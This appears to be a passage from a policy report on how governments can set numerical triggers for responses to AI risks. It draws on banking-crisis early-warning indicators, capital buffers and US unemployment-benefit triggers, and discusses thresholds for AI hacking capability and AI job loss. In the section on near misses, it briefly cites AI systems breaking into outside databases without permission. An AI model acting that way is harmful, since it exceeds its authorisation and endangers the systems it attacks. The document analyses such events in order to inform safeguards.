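The ratio ranks B higher whatever the official's θ. Detken, Weeken and colleagues (2014), in *Operationalising the countercyclical capital buffer*, warn that the ratio is often lowest at very high thresholds, which rarely trigger an alarm. In the invented record, a threshold that caught one pre-crisis period out of ten and never gave a false alarm would have a ratio of zero, the best possible. Aldasoro and colleagues avoid this by choosing the lowest ratio only among thresholds that catch at least two thirds of crises, which would exclude B.

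The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of pre-crisis periods caught against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under the curve is 0.5 for an indicator no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. With only thresholds A and B, joining their points to the corners of the graph with straight lines would give an area of 0.76.

Detken and colleagues rejected any indicator with an area under the curve below 0.6. They also rejected any that, with θ at 0.5, missed more than half of pre-crisis periods, gave false alarms in more than half of calm periods, or had a usefulness below 0.1. The area does not depend on θ, so it is a good way to choose between indicators but cannot be used to set the threshold.

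### Who decides how bad a miss is

Choosing θ is a political decision because it determines who is harmed by each kind of error. In 2009 Alessi and Detken thought a realistic θ for central bankers was below 0.5. They reasoned that a central bank that missed a boom could soften the crash with cheap money, whereas one that acted on a false alarm would face public anger for having "spoiled the party". They added that the financial crisis might have raised θ. Five years later, Detken and colleagues assumed that policymakers minded missing a crisis at least as much as a false alarm. A policymaker who moved from the first view to the second would pick a lower threshold from the same data.

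Analysts cannot determine the right threshold by adding up costs. *Improving EWIs for banking crises* (Drehmann and Juselius, 2012) cites simulations in which realistic assumptions about the costs of crises and of regulation supported a very wide range of preferences between missed crises and false alarms, including caring almost entirely about one of the two. Analysts can still show a minister what each threshold would miss and how often it would raise a false alarm, then leave her to make the choice and be accountable for it.

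The best threshold also depends on how well the response works. In Drehmann and Juselius's simple model, acting has a cost and reduces the damage from a crisis by some fraction. Suppose acting costs 1 unit and a crisis costs 10. If acting prevents half the damage, each extra crisis caught saves 4 units after the cost of acting. Moving from B to A then saves 12 units on three more catches and loses 9 to false alarms, so A is better. If acting prevents only 30% of the damage, the three catches save 6 units and B is better. A weak response therefore justifies a higher threshold, and officials need at least a rough idea of the response before they can set the threshold.

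In their model, if an indicator carries no information, the policymaker should either always act or never act. Always acting amounts to a permanent minimum standard. If no test of AI models predicted the harm a government feared, its choice would be between permanent protections and none.

One indicator can have several thresholds, because some responses are more disruptive than others. Detken and colleagues note that an unpublished warning may justify a higher θ, since a false alarm leads only to an internal review. In the hacking example, the cyber agency's warning would have a lower threshold than the minister's restriction. Aldasoro and colleagues similarly set an amber level that catches at least 90% of past crises and a red level that catches at least two thirds.

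### When the indicator grows exponentially

Dangerous levels of debt build up over years, so a bank regulator can wait a few quarters to see whether a rise lasts. But the length of task that AI models can complete doubles every few months, so the government has to set its trigger far below the level it fears.

Suppose officials judge that a model becomes dangerous once it can complete hacking tasks that take a skilled human 160 hours, or four working weeks. They expect eight months to pass between a model reaching the trigger level and the protections being ready. That includes up to two months until the next round of tests, one month to run and check them, two months to decide, and three months for hospitals and network operators to strengthen their systems. These are invented figures. If the task length doubles every four months, it will double twice during the delay, so the trigger has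 to be a quarter of the danger level, or 40 hours. In general:

trigger level = danger level × 2^(−total delay ÷ doubling time)

If the doubling time falls to two months, the task length doubles four times during the same delay, and the trigger drops to 10 hours.

The trigger depends heavily on the doubling time. With the danger level and delay in this example, the AI Security Institute's revision of its estimate from eight months to 4.7 would lower the trigger from 80 hours to 49. Leaving out part of the delay makes the trigger too high. An official who forgot the two-month wait for the next tests would set it at 57 hours instead of 40, and the protections could be two months late. The wait matters because new models arrive in steps, and one released just after a round of tests may already be well past the trigger.

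A 10-hour trigger might also have gone off before the government adopted it, because Claude Mythos Preview already completes the institute's longest tasks. Officials would then have to respond at once, knowing they were late, or find a way to respond faster. Cutting the delay from eight months to four would let them raise the trigger back to 40 hours, even with a two-month doubling time.

Delays are hard to cut, though. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) argues that human and institutional responses may not speed up along with AI progress. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that agree to pause AI development. If the country that is behind cheats, the leader must detect this and respond before the cheater catches up. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the estimated catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two.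 If detection and response took nine months in total, they would be fast enough when the agreement was signed but too slow a year later.

A government could write the formula into its rule, so that the trigger moved with each new estimate of the doubling time without renegotiation. Sarlin and von Schweinitz identify a drawback of moving thresholds: a change in the threshold can set off a response, when a response should follow from a change in the danger. Publishing the measured task length alongside the trigger level would at least let outsiders see which of the two had moved.

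### Errors, margins and flickering

The 40-hour trigger depends on testers measuring the task length correctly. If the result is off by a factor of 2.3, a model measured at 40 hours could really be at 92, which would leave the government about three months instead of eight. Officials could guard against this by dividing the trigger by 2.3, which lowers it to about 17 hours. But if the measurements were right, the trigger would go off nearly five months earlier than necessary.

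Signals can also come too early. Drehmann and Juselius want banking indicators to give at least one year's notice but no more than five. They set the upper limit because restrictions introduced while a boom is still popular draw criticism, which can weaken them. Safety margins can also accumulate unnoticed. If the testers, the cyber agency and the minister each halve the number to be safe, 40 hours becomes five. It is better for the testers to report their best estimate with its range, and for the minister to apply a single margin publicly.

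Another approach is to build uncertainty into the rule. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common minimum standard for AI companies based on a 32-step attack on a practice corporate network, with the number of attempts and the computing budget fixed in advance. A model would need stronger safeguards once its rate of completing the whole attack was distinguishable from zero, meaning that the lower end of the estimated range was above zero. This condition is meant to prevent one lucky run from triggering the requirement. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts, which is consistent with a true rate between about 3% and 56%.

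The condition does not achieve that, because with the type of confidence interval used, a single completion lifts the lower end above zero however many attempts the model had. If the rule required the lower end to exceed 5%, a model would need three completions in ten attempts.

Using the lower end also means that testers have to show that a model is dangerous. A government with a high θ could use the upper end and require them to show that it is safe. This standard is demanding because a model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of up to 31%.

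Measurements close to a threshold can cross it repeatedly. If a model scored 41 hours in March and 38 in April, after testers repaired a faulty task, a rule with a single threshold of 40 hours would impose the restriction and then lift it. Drehmann and Juselius prefer indicators that give a lasting signal to ones that keep switching on and off. The government could reduce this switching by imposing the restriction at 40 hours and lifting it only below 25, provided that the gap is wider than the ordinary variation between tests.

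The off level may need a different indicator. Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2011), in *Anchoring countercyclical capital buffers*, found that the gap between credit and its long-term trend gave good early warning of banking crises but was a poor guide to when banks should be allowed to use the capital they had built up. Credit spreads, the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay, were a better guide, though they gave many false signals. In the hacking example, the abilities of the best models are unlikely to shrink, so a restriction that ended only when the measured task length fell might never end. It would make more sense to lift the restriction once hospital defences could reliably stop the model in tests.

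### Combining several indicators

A government with several indicators can respond when any one of them crosses its threshold, when a majority do, or when all of them do. Suppose that each of three indicators misses 30% of crises and gives a false alarm in 20% of calm periods, and that their errors are unrelated:

| Rule | Missed signals | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One indicator alone | 30% | 20% |
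| Any of the three | 3% | 49% |
| At least two of the three | 22% | 10% |
| All three | 66% | 1% |

The majority rule beats a single indicator on both counts. The other two rules reduce one error a great deal by increasing the other.

Aldasoro and colleagues found that debt predicted crises better when combined with property prices. On its own, the share of income that households and firms spend on servicing debt had a noise-to-signal ratio of about 22%. When they also required a recent property boom, the ratio fell to 12%, and the combined signal still caught two thirds of crises. The second condition removed so many false alarms that they could lower the debt threshold from 1.8 to 0.4 percentage points above the long-run average. They counted a property boom at any time in the previous three years, because property prices often slow shortly before a crisis. Requiring both signals at the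 same time would have turned off the alarm late in the boom.

These gains shrink when indicators are wrong for the same reasons. Three hacking tests with the same limit on computing effort would probably all underestimate the same model's abilities. The hacking task length, a count of real attacks and the results of attempts to break a model's safeguards are more likely to be wrong for different reasons.

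The rule must also specify what happens when a result is missing. If every indicator has to cross its threshold, a company can block the response by withholding one result, but a single faulty test can trigger the response when one indicator is enough.

### Setting a threshold without past catastrophes

Even in finance, there are few past crises to learn from. Aldasoro and colleagues had at most 30, and 12 of the 19 in their smaller sample belonged to the same global crisis. Alessi and Detken wanted to test their indicators as if in real time, but they could not choose thresholds that way because they would have needed at least one costly boom and bust before every point in the test. In simulations and two real datasets, Sarlin and von Schweinitz found that thresholds fitted to past crises partly reflected noise. These thresholds shifted as new data arrived, and on average they did worse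 on new cases than thresholds set in advance.

There are no past AI catastrophes to fit, so nobody can calculate T1 or T2 for a trigger meant to prevent one. Sarlin and von Schweinitz offer a partial solution. If the indicator is itself the probability of a crisis, the threshold depends only on the policymaker's preferences. An official who thinks a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm should act once the probability passes 20%, because at that point the expected losses from acting and not acting are equal. She can set that threshold without any past crises, but she would need them to check whether the probabilities are right. The substitutes for a historical record are mostly attempts to provide that check.

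**Expert elicitation** collects specialists' estimates in a structured way, often over several rounds in which they see one another's answers and revise their own. Anterola and colleagues think it is much stronger for hacking than for biological weapons. Experts on hacking can draw on decades of reports about software flaws and break-ins, and later data can correct their estimates. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that no outcomes exist to test the estimates against. Elicitation can still show how far experts on these attacks disagree, but not which of them is right.

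**Threat modelling** breaks a harm into the steps an attacker must complete. If every step is necessary, the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, given that the earlier ones worked. For example, an attack whose three steps have chances of 90%, 90% and 5% succeeds about 4% of the time. An AI model that makes the first two steps certain raises this only to 5%, but one that raises the last step to 50% makes the attack ten times as likely to succeed. Officials can use this calculation to decide which AI abilities to monitor. Anterola and colleagues find that AI already helps a great deal with planning a biological attack, while the main obstacles are physical or require hands-on skill. They add that those obstacles are eroding, and that an attacker who can choose between several routes at one step is more likely to complete it.

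Threat models can also be used to estimate harm, by multiplying the number of attacks by their chance of success and the damage each one does. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime. They chose most of the inputs themselves and left out any help that AI gives to defenders. They also assumed that cybercrime already costs $500 billion a year, but the true figure could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They therefore do not base their proposed trigger on the dollar estimate, which seems right.

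To turn a threat model into a threshold, someone must also specify how much harm is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds that OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not explicitly connect its capability thresholds to that definition.

**Limits borrowed from existing rules** can define how much harm is acceptable. Aviation limits the chance of catastrophic failure, and California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by harm to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. These limits have some legitimacy because a public body has already adopted them. But setting a limit for AI still involves what Frontier Model Forum calls "difficult discussions around normative tradeoffs", and the units may not match. Anterola and colleagues compare their yearly total,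 which comes mostly from many small crimes, with the California figure, which applies to a single incident. A borrowed limit also doesn't establish which test score corresponds to that much harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that most existing AI standards were written for narrower systems, so they are of limited help.

**Earlier AI models** are another possible reference point. For AI that automates AI research, Anterola and colleagues could not model the harm. They looked for the minimum that three companies' policies shared, and proposed a threshold at which a model speeds up AI progress to at least five times its trend rate for three months. This is easier to check than a probability of disaster, but the companies' agreement is not evidence that a fourfold acceleration, which falls below the threshold, is safe.

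*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that companies that compare each model with the last one can gradually come to treat intolerable risks as normal. If each model may be up to 20% more dangerous than its predecessor, ten such increases can produce a model six times as dangerous as the starting point without any model crossing the threshold. Comparing each model with what people can do without AI is less risky because that baseline stays fixed.

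**Near misses** are the only substitute that supplies new facts about real events. Alessi and Detken similarly studied booms in asset prices instead of banking crises, because there were enough booms to analyse. Of the 45 they could classify, 29 were followed by serious economic damage. Cases of AI systems breaking into outside databases without permission could serve as near misses for a hacking catastrophe. But a near miss is informative only if it shares causes with the catastrophe, and the count depends on companies reporting it, so zero reports may mean either that nothing happened or that nobody looked.

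In the hacking example, officials would have to base the 160-hour danger level on a threat model and expert judgement, and could then correct it after near misses. Suppose a model with a measured task length of 60 hours got through most of a real hospital network before someone noticed. Officials would have good reason to lower the danger level to 60 hours. With the same delay and doubling time, the trigger would then fall from 40 hours to 15.

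## Thresholds in economic policy: bank capital buffers and unemployment benefits

Governments have used numerical triggers in economic policy for decades, so there is a record of what happened when an indicator crossed its threshold. European bank regulators watch an indicator of excessive borrowing but decide for themselves how to respond, while the United States automatically extends unemployment benefits when a state's unemployment rate is high enough. Both have gone wrong in different ways that are relevant to recent proposals to help workers who lose their jobs to AI.

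### The countercyclical capital buffer

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from its owners and absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators require capital equal to a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. The countercyclical capital buffer is an extra requirement that regulators impose when credit grows unusually fast. They release it in a downturn so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, designed the buffer after the 2007–2008 financial crisis, and European regulators have had the power to use it since 2014.

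The committee's main indicator is the credit-to-GDP gap, which is total credit to households and non-financial companies as a percentage of GDP, minus the long-term trend of that percentage. If credit is 156% of GDP and the trend is 150%, the gap is 6 percentage points. The trend comes from the Hodrick–Prescott filter, a statistical method that chooses the trend values g to make this sum as small as possible, where y is the actual percentage in each quarter t:

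Σ (yₜ − gₜ)² + λ · Σ [(gₜ − gₜ₋₁) − (gₜ₋₁ − gₜ₋₂)]²

The first part grows when the trend strays from the data, and the second grows when the trend bends, so a larger λ (lambda) gives a smoother trend. Studies of ordinary business cycles set λ at 1,600 for quarterly data. Credit cycles last about four times as long, according to *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* (Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, 2014). The usual conversion multiplies 1,600 by four to the fourth power, which gives roughly the 400,000 that the Basel method uses. Each quarter, analysts run the filter only on data up to that quarter, because regulators don't have later data when they make a decision.

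The Basel guide then converts the gap into a buffer. Döme and Sigmund (2025), in *From Official Guidelines to Practice*, give the formula. Below a gap of 2 percentage points the buffer is zero, and above 10 it is 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. For a gap x in between, it is:

buffer rate (%) = 0.3125x − 0.625

A gap of 6 gives 1.25%, so a bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets would need another €1.25 billion of capital. This sloping schedule avoids much of the repeated switching on and off that a single threshold can cause. An error of one point in the gap changes the buffer by about 0.3 points, so a gap that fluctuates around 2 makes little difference to any bank.

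The guide is non-binding and works as a loose comply-or-explain rule. National authorities start from the gap, consider other indicators, and refer to the guide when they explain their decision, an approach the Basel Committee calls "guided discretion".

### How well the gap predicts crises

Drehmann and Tsatsaronis compared six indicators across 26 countries from 1980 to 2012, using the area under the ROC curve. The credit-to-GDP gap was the best single indicator for warnings two to five years ahead. Closer to a crisis, the share of income that borrowers spend on servicing debt did better. The gap's timing suits the buffer, because banks may get up to a year to raise the capital and the Basel Committee wants a signal at least two to three years before a crisis. Both economists worked at the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the committee whose choice they were defending, but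 their article concedes much to the critics.

One criticism is that new data can considerably change the estimated trend, and the estimate is least reliable for the latest quarter, the only one a regulator acts on. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis reply that this matters only if it makes the warnings worse. They recalculated the gap using later data to estimate each quarter's trend, and this version predicted crises better only at horizons of less than a year. At the horizons regulators need, the gap calculated from the data available at the time did much better. This is a good answer because, for setting the buffer, an indicator's ability to give warning matters more than whether its trend is "true".

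The gap predicts crises less well in emerging economies. In a larger set of 53 countries, it still beat chance for emerging economies, but only marginally at horizons beyond three years. The comparison is weak because the emerging-economy group contained at most ten crises. Credit can also grow quickly for good reasons while a country's banking system is developing, and the indicator cannot distinguish this growth from a dangerous boom.

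In any country, a long boom makes the gap a less reliable warning because the trend gradually catches up. In the Netherlands the gap signalled danger from 1998 to 2004 and then stopped, four years before the crisis. Changes in how statisticians compile the data can also distort the gap. Japan's credit series jumped by about 10 percentage points in 1998 for this reason, and in a simulation the effect of such a jump took more than 20 years to disappear.

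Deciding when to release the buffer is even harder. Early in a recession, GDP can fall faster than debt, which pushes the gap up just when banks need relief. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis accept that the gap can mislead in such periods, but argue more generally that it should inform officials' judgement without dictating it. They also argue that no indicator is infallible and that combinations do better than any single one. These arguments support using the gap as a warning, but they don't show whether officials with so much discretion will act on it.

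### What European authorities did

Döme, of Liechtenstein's financial regulator, and Sigmund, of Austria's central bank, tested this on the buffer rates that authorities announced in the European Union, Norway and Iceland. Their main dataset has 709 quarterly observations from 29 countries, covering 2015 through 2023. They combined it with credit data, the economic indicators that the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) recommends for setting the buffer, and a World Bank survey of how countries organise and fund bank supervision.

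A regression tested whether the announced rate followed the rate in the Basel guide from two or four quarters earlier, a lag that allows for the delay before data reach officials. If authorities had followed the guide, the announced rate would have been about one percentage point higher for each one-point increase in the guide rate. With a two-quarter lag, the estimated change was −0.03 points, with a standard error of 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero and far from one. A second type of model, which accounts for the rate staying between 0 and 2.5%, gave similar results.

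The recommended indicators, which include growth in loans to households and companies, house prices relative to GDP, the current account and the strength of banks' balance sheets, explained little more. When Döme and Sigmund compared each country with its own past, their first model showed no significant effect from any indicator of excessive credit. In a fuller model, a wider credit gap and unusually high house prices were associated with lower buffers, the reverse of what the recommendation intends. There was weaker evidence that a higher ratio of credit to GDP was associated with higher buffers. They conclude that authorities do not rely on these variables. This is slightly too strong, because faster growth in household loans was associated with higher buffers in the versions that also compared countries with one another. Some authorities may respond to this growth, or countries with fast-growing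 mortgage lending may simply tend to have strict regulators.

Two other factors mattered more. Countries with a policy of holding some buffer even in normal times had rates about one percentage point higher than the rest. This is nearly true by definition, but it shows that a standing policy accounted for far more of the variation than the state of the credit cycle did. Rates were also about 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points higher where banks did not help pay for their own supervision. Döme and Sigmund suggest that banks may influence the supervisors they fund. But only seven countries fund supervision without banks, and two of them, the Czech Republic and Sweden, had a standing buffer throughout, so those two may account for much of the result.

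The study also applies the guide to the years before 2008, when it did not yet exist. Nearly all the countries with a gap above 2 points in 2005 and 2006 later suffered badly in the crisis. By the end of 2006, the guide would have required about €287 billion of extra capital across the European Union. EU governments spent about €240 billion supporting financial institutions between 2007 and 2017.

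The comparison is encouraging, but Döme and Sigmund call their figure an upper bound. It assumes that banks would have added the full amount to the capital they already held, and that the requirement would not have slowed their lending. Banks may also get a year to comply, so the amount in place at the end of 2006 might have been closer to the €235 billion that the guide implied a year earlier. The figure is also a total for the whole Union, and spare capital in one country's banks does not cover losses in another's. The study's list of countries that the guide would have flagged does not include Germany, although the German government rescued several banks.

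### Inaction bias and the standing buffer

Inaction bias is officials' tendency to put off a precaution whose drawbacks are immediate and whose benefits come later, if at all. A higher buffer annoys banks and borrowers during a boom, and if it works, nobody sees the damage it prevented. Guided discretion does little to prevent this bias, since officials can nearly always point to some other indicator to justify waiting another quarter.

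Germany followed the same pattern. Its authority set a 0.25% buffer in the second quarter of 2019, gave banks time to comply, and cancelled it before it took effect, when the pandemic arrived in March 2020. Döme and Sigmund also cite Edge and Liang, who found that countries with stronger arrangements for governing financial stability were more likely to raise the buffer, while the credit-to-GDP gap made no difference.

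However, inaction bias does not explain all the low rates. The announced buffer averaged 0.30% over the whole period, but the guide itself averaged only 0.16%. The median gap was about −17 percentage points, partly because the boom before 2008 had raised the trend. Credit in a typical country would have had to rise by almost 19% of GDP relative to trend before the guide required any buffer. Inaction was therefore often consistent with the guide, whether or not authorities were following it.

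When the pandemic hit in March 2020, almost every European authority that had a buffer cut it or released it completely, but most had built up little to release. Better measurement of credit would not have predicted the shock, because it had nothing to do with excessive credit.

Many authorities have since adopted a positive cycle-neutral buffer, which banks hold in normal times and the authority can release after any kind of shock. By the end of 2023, Döme and Sigmund counted nine countries with such a policy, including Estonia from late 2022 and the Netherlands from 2023. The policy works against inaction bias because the buffer is already in place and officials only have to decide when to release it. Releasing it is also popular, which may explain why authorities did so quickly in 2020.

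A standing buffer has a continuing cost. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis cite median estimates that one extra percentage point of required capital lowers GDP by 0.1 to 0.2%, with a positive long-run effect from safer banks. If those estimates are right, the cost is modest for protection that does not depend on forecasting the next crisis. A permanent measure that halted lending would be much harder to justify.

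### Automatic benefits for the unemployed

American unemployment benefits usually last up to 26 weeks. Under a 1970 law, the Extended Benefits programme adds 13 or 20 weeks when unemployment in a state is high, without a new decision by Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* (2026) sets out the triggers, which use two measures. The insured unemployment rate comes from benefit claims and covers workers in jobs with unemployment insurance. The total unemployment rate comes from a household survey and includes people who are looking for work but not claiming benefits.

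| Trigger | Rate required | Look-back condition | Extra weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory in every state | Insured rate of at least 5%, over 13 weeks | At least 120% of the average for the same weeks in the past two years | 13 |
| Optional | Insured rate of at least 6% | None | 13 |
| Optional | Total rate of at least 6.5%, over three months | At least 110% of the rate in the same months of either of the past two years | 13 |
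| Optional, with the 6.5% trigger | Total rate of at least 8% | The same 110% condition | 20 |

The look-back condition can end benefits while unemployment stays high. Suppose a state has only the compulsory trigger, and its insured rate rises from 2% to 5.5% and stays there. In the first year, 5.5% is far above the earlier average of 2%. In the second year, the average is 3.75%, and 5.5% is still 147% of it. By the third year, the average is also 5.5%, so the ratio falls to 100% and the benefits stop.

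Weekly claims rise and fall with the seasons. Researchers cited by Bell, Hedin and colleagues in *Why Extended UI Benefits were Turned Off Prematurely* attribute the look-back mainly to the cost and difficulty of adjusting each state's figures for this. Comparing the same weeks in earlier years was a cheaper, simpler substitute. *Extending Unemployment Insurance Benefits in Recessions* (Congdon and Vroman, 2021) recounts that after the recession of 2007–2009, Congress temporarily let states look back three years instead of two. That postponed the problem, and the change expired in 2013.

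The insured rate has another flaw. Since a change to the programme in 1980, it has excluded people who have used up their regular benefits and moved on to an extension. When many people stay unemployed for a long time, they therefore drop out of the indicator that determines whether their benefits continue.

In Minnesota, the official insured unemployment rate fell to 4.80% in late 2020, below the 5% threshold, and the Extended Benefits programme switched off in December. The official rate left out people claiming extensions. When Bell and colleagues included them, the rate was 7.41%. In the last week of payments, 25,302 people in the state were receiving Extended Benefits. The programme switched off in 33 states and territories between the autumn of 2020 and April 2021, and Bell and colleagues found that more than 300,000 people had been receiving these payments beforehand. Many could soon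 claim under a temporary pandemic programme that Congress renewed, so they did not all lose their income for long. But this required a new law, which an automatic trigger is meant to make unnecessary.

Some of the payments would have continued under a different indicator. Arizona's Extended Benefits ended on 12 December 2020. In the next week's figures from the U.S. Department of Labor's *Trigger Notice No. 2020* (2020), the state's insured unemployment rate was 4.16% and its total unemployment rate was 7.4%, high enough to satisfy the optional 6.5% trigger based on the total rate.

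States have tended to choose their triggers according to who pays. States normally cover half the cost of Extended Benefits. When the federal government began temporarily paying nearly the full cost in 2009, 26 states and the District of Columbia joined the 12 states that already used the more responsive trigger, which is based on the total unemployment rate. Congdon and Vroman report an estimate that these adoptions accounted for more than two thirds of the people who first received Extended Benefits between 2008 and 2012. During the pandemic, 13 states adopted that trigger with a clause to drop it when the federal money ended.

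The automatic programme, Extended Benefits, supplied only a small part of the help. It paid out $29.5 billion between 2008 and 2013, compared with about $230 billion from a temporary programme that Congress created and extended 11 times. Congress let the temporary programme lapse three times in 2010, once for seven weeks, and many claimants stopped filing and had to apply again. Extended Benefits avoided those delays, and in 2020 it switched on in every state except South Dakota. Its weaknesses were the choice of indicator and the abrupt ending. When a state's trigger switches off, all payments stop at once, even for someone who has just started receiving them.

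### The Sahm rule

A good trigger for recession aid should respond while unemployment is still rising. In 2019, the economist Claudia Sahm proposed one to start automatic payments to households early in a recession. Her rule compares the average national unemployment rate over the latest three months with the lowest three-month average of the previous 12 months. If the latest average is at least 0.5 percentage points higher, a recession has probably begun. The rule matched past American recessions closely, with very few false alarms.

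In July 2024 the unemployment rate reached 4.3%. The three-month average was 4.13%, which was 0.53 points above its low of 3.6% a year earlier, so the Sahm rule signalled a recession. The economy instead kept growing that year. Sahm herself had warned that the signal might be misleading, because immigration had brought more people into the labour market. The rule does not distinguish between unemployment that rises because workers are losing jobs and unemployment that rises because new workers are still looking for one.

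The harm from a false alarm depends on the response it triggers. The *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Ron Wyden, would use almost exactly Sahm's formula to trigger 13 extra weeks of unemployment benefits nationwide. If it had been law during the 2024 false alarm, the cost would have been limited, because only people who had used up their regular benefits could have claimed the extra weeks. Sending cheques to every household, as Sahm originally proposed, would have cost much more.

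The bill also addresses most of the faults of the current programme. It would start benefits when the average unemployment rate of a state or the whole country reached 5.5%, and the number of extra weeks would rise in steps to 52 at 8.5%. It would abolish the look-back on the insured rate. The federal government would pay the full cost, so states would no longer have a reason to prefer a less sensitive trigger. People with benefits left when the trigger switched off could keep collecting them for up to six months.

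The exit rule for the Sahm-style trigger is stricter than the entry rule. The average unemployment rate would have to fall for two months in a row, be below 5.5%, and be less than 1.5 percentage points above its level when the trigger first switched on. This should limit how often the trigger switches on and off.

### Triggers for AI job loss

In 2025 and 2026, legislators and AI companies proposed tying help for workers to signs that AI was taking jobs. The proposals differ mainly in whether they use general unemployment or try to count the jobs that AI has eliminated.

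Anthropic (2026) chose general unemployment as the main trigger in its economic policy framework because people understand it and governments already measure it regularly. At around 5% unemployment, Anthropic proposes preparatory measures such as investment accounts for citizens and insurance against lower wages. At around 10%, it would expand unemployment insurance and support rules that slow the replacement of workers by companies. Above historical peaks, it would consider new taxes and lasting income support. Anthropic criticises Extended Benefits because that programme's triggers can respond late and unevenly across states, and proposes a uniform, automatic extension.

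Anthropic's unemployment levels would trigger responses too late if governments used them literally. In the Great Recession, American unemployment reached 10% only at its peak, in October 2009, and the optional trigger for extended unemployment benefits in existing law is 6.5%. The levels are more useful as descriptions of how bad things might get than as thresholds. Anthropic does put the slowest policy, the investment accounts, in the first tier, arguing that it must start before the disruption is visible. It also wants governments to watch wages, underemployment and the share of people in the workforce, but attaches no values or responses to these.

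OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* similarly suggests cash, training and wage insurance that expand automatically when disruption caused by AI "exceeds defined thresholds". Its summary of the idea doesn't specify which indicator to use or what value would trigger the expansion, which are the difficult parts. The Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* objects to the company's mention of displacement in particular industries, comparing it with Trade Adjustment Assistance, a former programme for workers hurt by imports whose restrictive conditions kept many people out.

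Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reports that three Democrats introduced a bill in the House of Representatives in August 2026 that goes further by setting actual rates. Large AI companies would pay the greater of 2% of the value of the tokens their models process or 3% of their AI revenue. Those rates would apply while unemployment was 5% or less and would rise automatically as unemployment rose above that level. The money would create jobs in fields such as construction and care.

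This trigger's strengths are that the unemployment rate appears monthly, AI companies do not produce it, and no official has to prove that AI caused anything. Its weakness is that an oil shock or a banking crisis would raise the tax just as AI job losses would, in the middle of a recession. The tax is therefore a defensible way for a profitable industry to help pay for recessions, but a poor way to charge it for the damage it causes.

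Other proposals depend on identifying whether AI caused a layoff. A New Jersey bill described in MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks* would give workers displaced by AI another 26 weeks of benefits and require employers to give 90 days' notice before laying off 25 or more people because of AI. Employers could avoid the notice period by blaming weak sales, and dismissed workers would have an incentive to blame AI. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* questions whether anyone can reliably identify the cause. New York's governor told the state's labour department to add a checkbox to layoff notices for employers to say whether AI was the cause, according to the labour-law blog OnLabor. The responses are useful for monitoring, but a worker's benefits should not depend on a former employer's answer.

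The general unemployment rate could also miss the first people affected. In testimony to a Senate committee, Palagashvili said the clearest signs of harm were among people aged 22 to 25 trying to enter occupations highly exposed to AI, with no broad rise in unemployment among exposed workers. Regular unemployment benefits require past earnings, so a graduate who has never had a job does not qualify and is not counted in the insured unemployment rate. The total rate includes graduates who are looking for work, but a few hundred thousand of them would barely change the national rate. Hiring of young workers in exposed occupations would be a better early indicator. It is also noisier, so it would suit low-cost responses such as training places or a closer investigation.

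Triggers based on recent changes can also miss a slow rise. If AI raised unemployment by 0.4 points a year, the Sahm rule would never give a signal, because it compares the present only with the previous 12 months. Yet after five years the rate would be two points higher. The Extended Benefits look-back and the trend in the credit gap have the same weakness, since gradual deterioration shifts the baseline they use for comparison. A trigger set at a fixed level avoids this problem. If unemployment started at 4.3% and rose at the same pace, the 5.5% trigger in Wyden's bill would switch on after three years. It makes sense to use both kinds of trigger, one for sudden rises and one for high levels, however slowly they are reached.

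An exit rule is harder to write for AI than for a recession. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* points out that unemployment insurance was meant for temporary losses of income, not for lasting changes in which jobs exist. If the jobs do not return, benefits with a fixed number of weeks will run out, and benefits that last until unemployment falls may never end. Anthropic wants different policies for temporary and enduring shocks, but nobody will know at the start which kind is happening. A law could require the legislature to either end the temporary aid or replace it with something permanent by a set date, perhaps two years after the trigger switches on.

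## Writing the response in advance

The American rule for extending unemployment benefits specifies its thresholds to a tenth of a percentage point, yet it fails many claimants when the extension ends and payments stop for everyone at once. The imagined government has set a threshold of 40 hours for its hacking trigger but, unlike the American rule, has not decided what should happen when a model reaches it, including what the technology minister should do.

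### The parts of a complete response

A complete predefined response has nine parts, and leaving out any one of them causes its own kind of trouble. In the hacking example, the trouble might look like this:

| Part | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The trigger, including the test conditions | The developer disputes whether a result under a larger token budget counts |
| Who declares that a model has crossed the threshold | Everyone has seen the result, but each office waits for another to make it official |
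| Who acts | Two agencies each assume that the other has warned the hospitals |
| The deadline | The minister keeps the decision under review until the model is on sale |
| The action | Officials spend the lead time designing a response |
| Legal authority and money | A court suspends the restriction, or hospitals receive a warning they cannot afford to act on |
| Who may override the response, and how they must justify it | Someone overrides it anyway, informally and without leaving a record |
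| The exit rule | The restriction outlasts the danger, or ends while the danger continues |
| The review date | The threshold stays at 40 hours after the doubling time has changed |

The official who declares that an indicator has crossed its threshold should preferably not be the one who has to act on it. A minister who is reluctant to restrict a popular product has a motive to doubt the measurement, while the head of a testing institute only has to report it.

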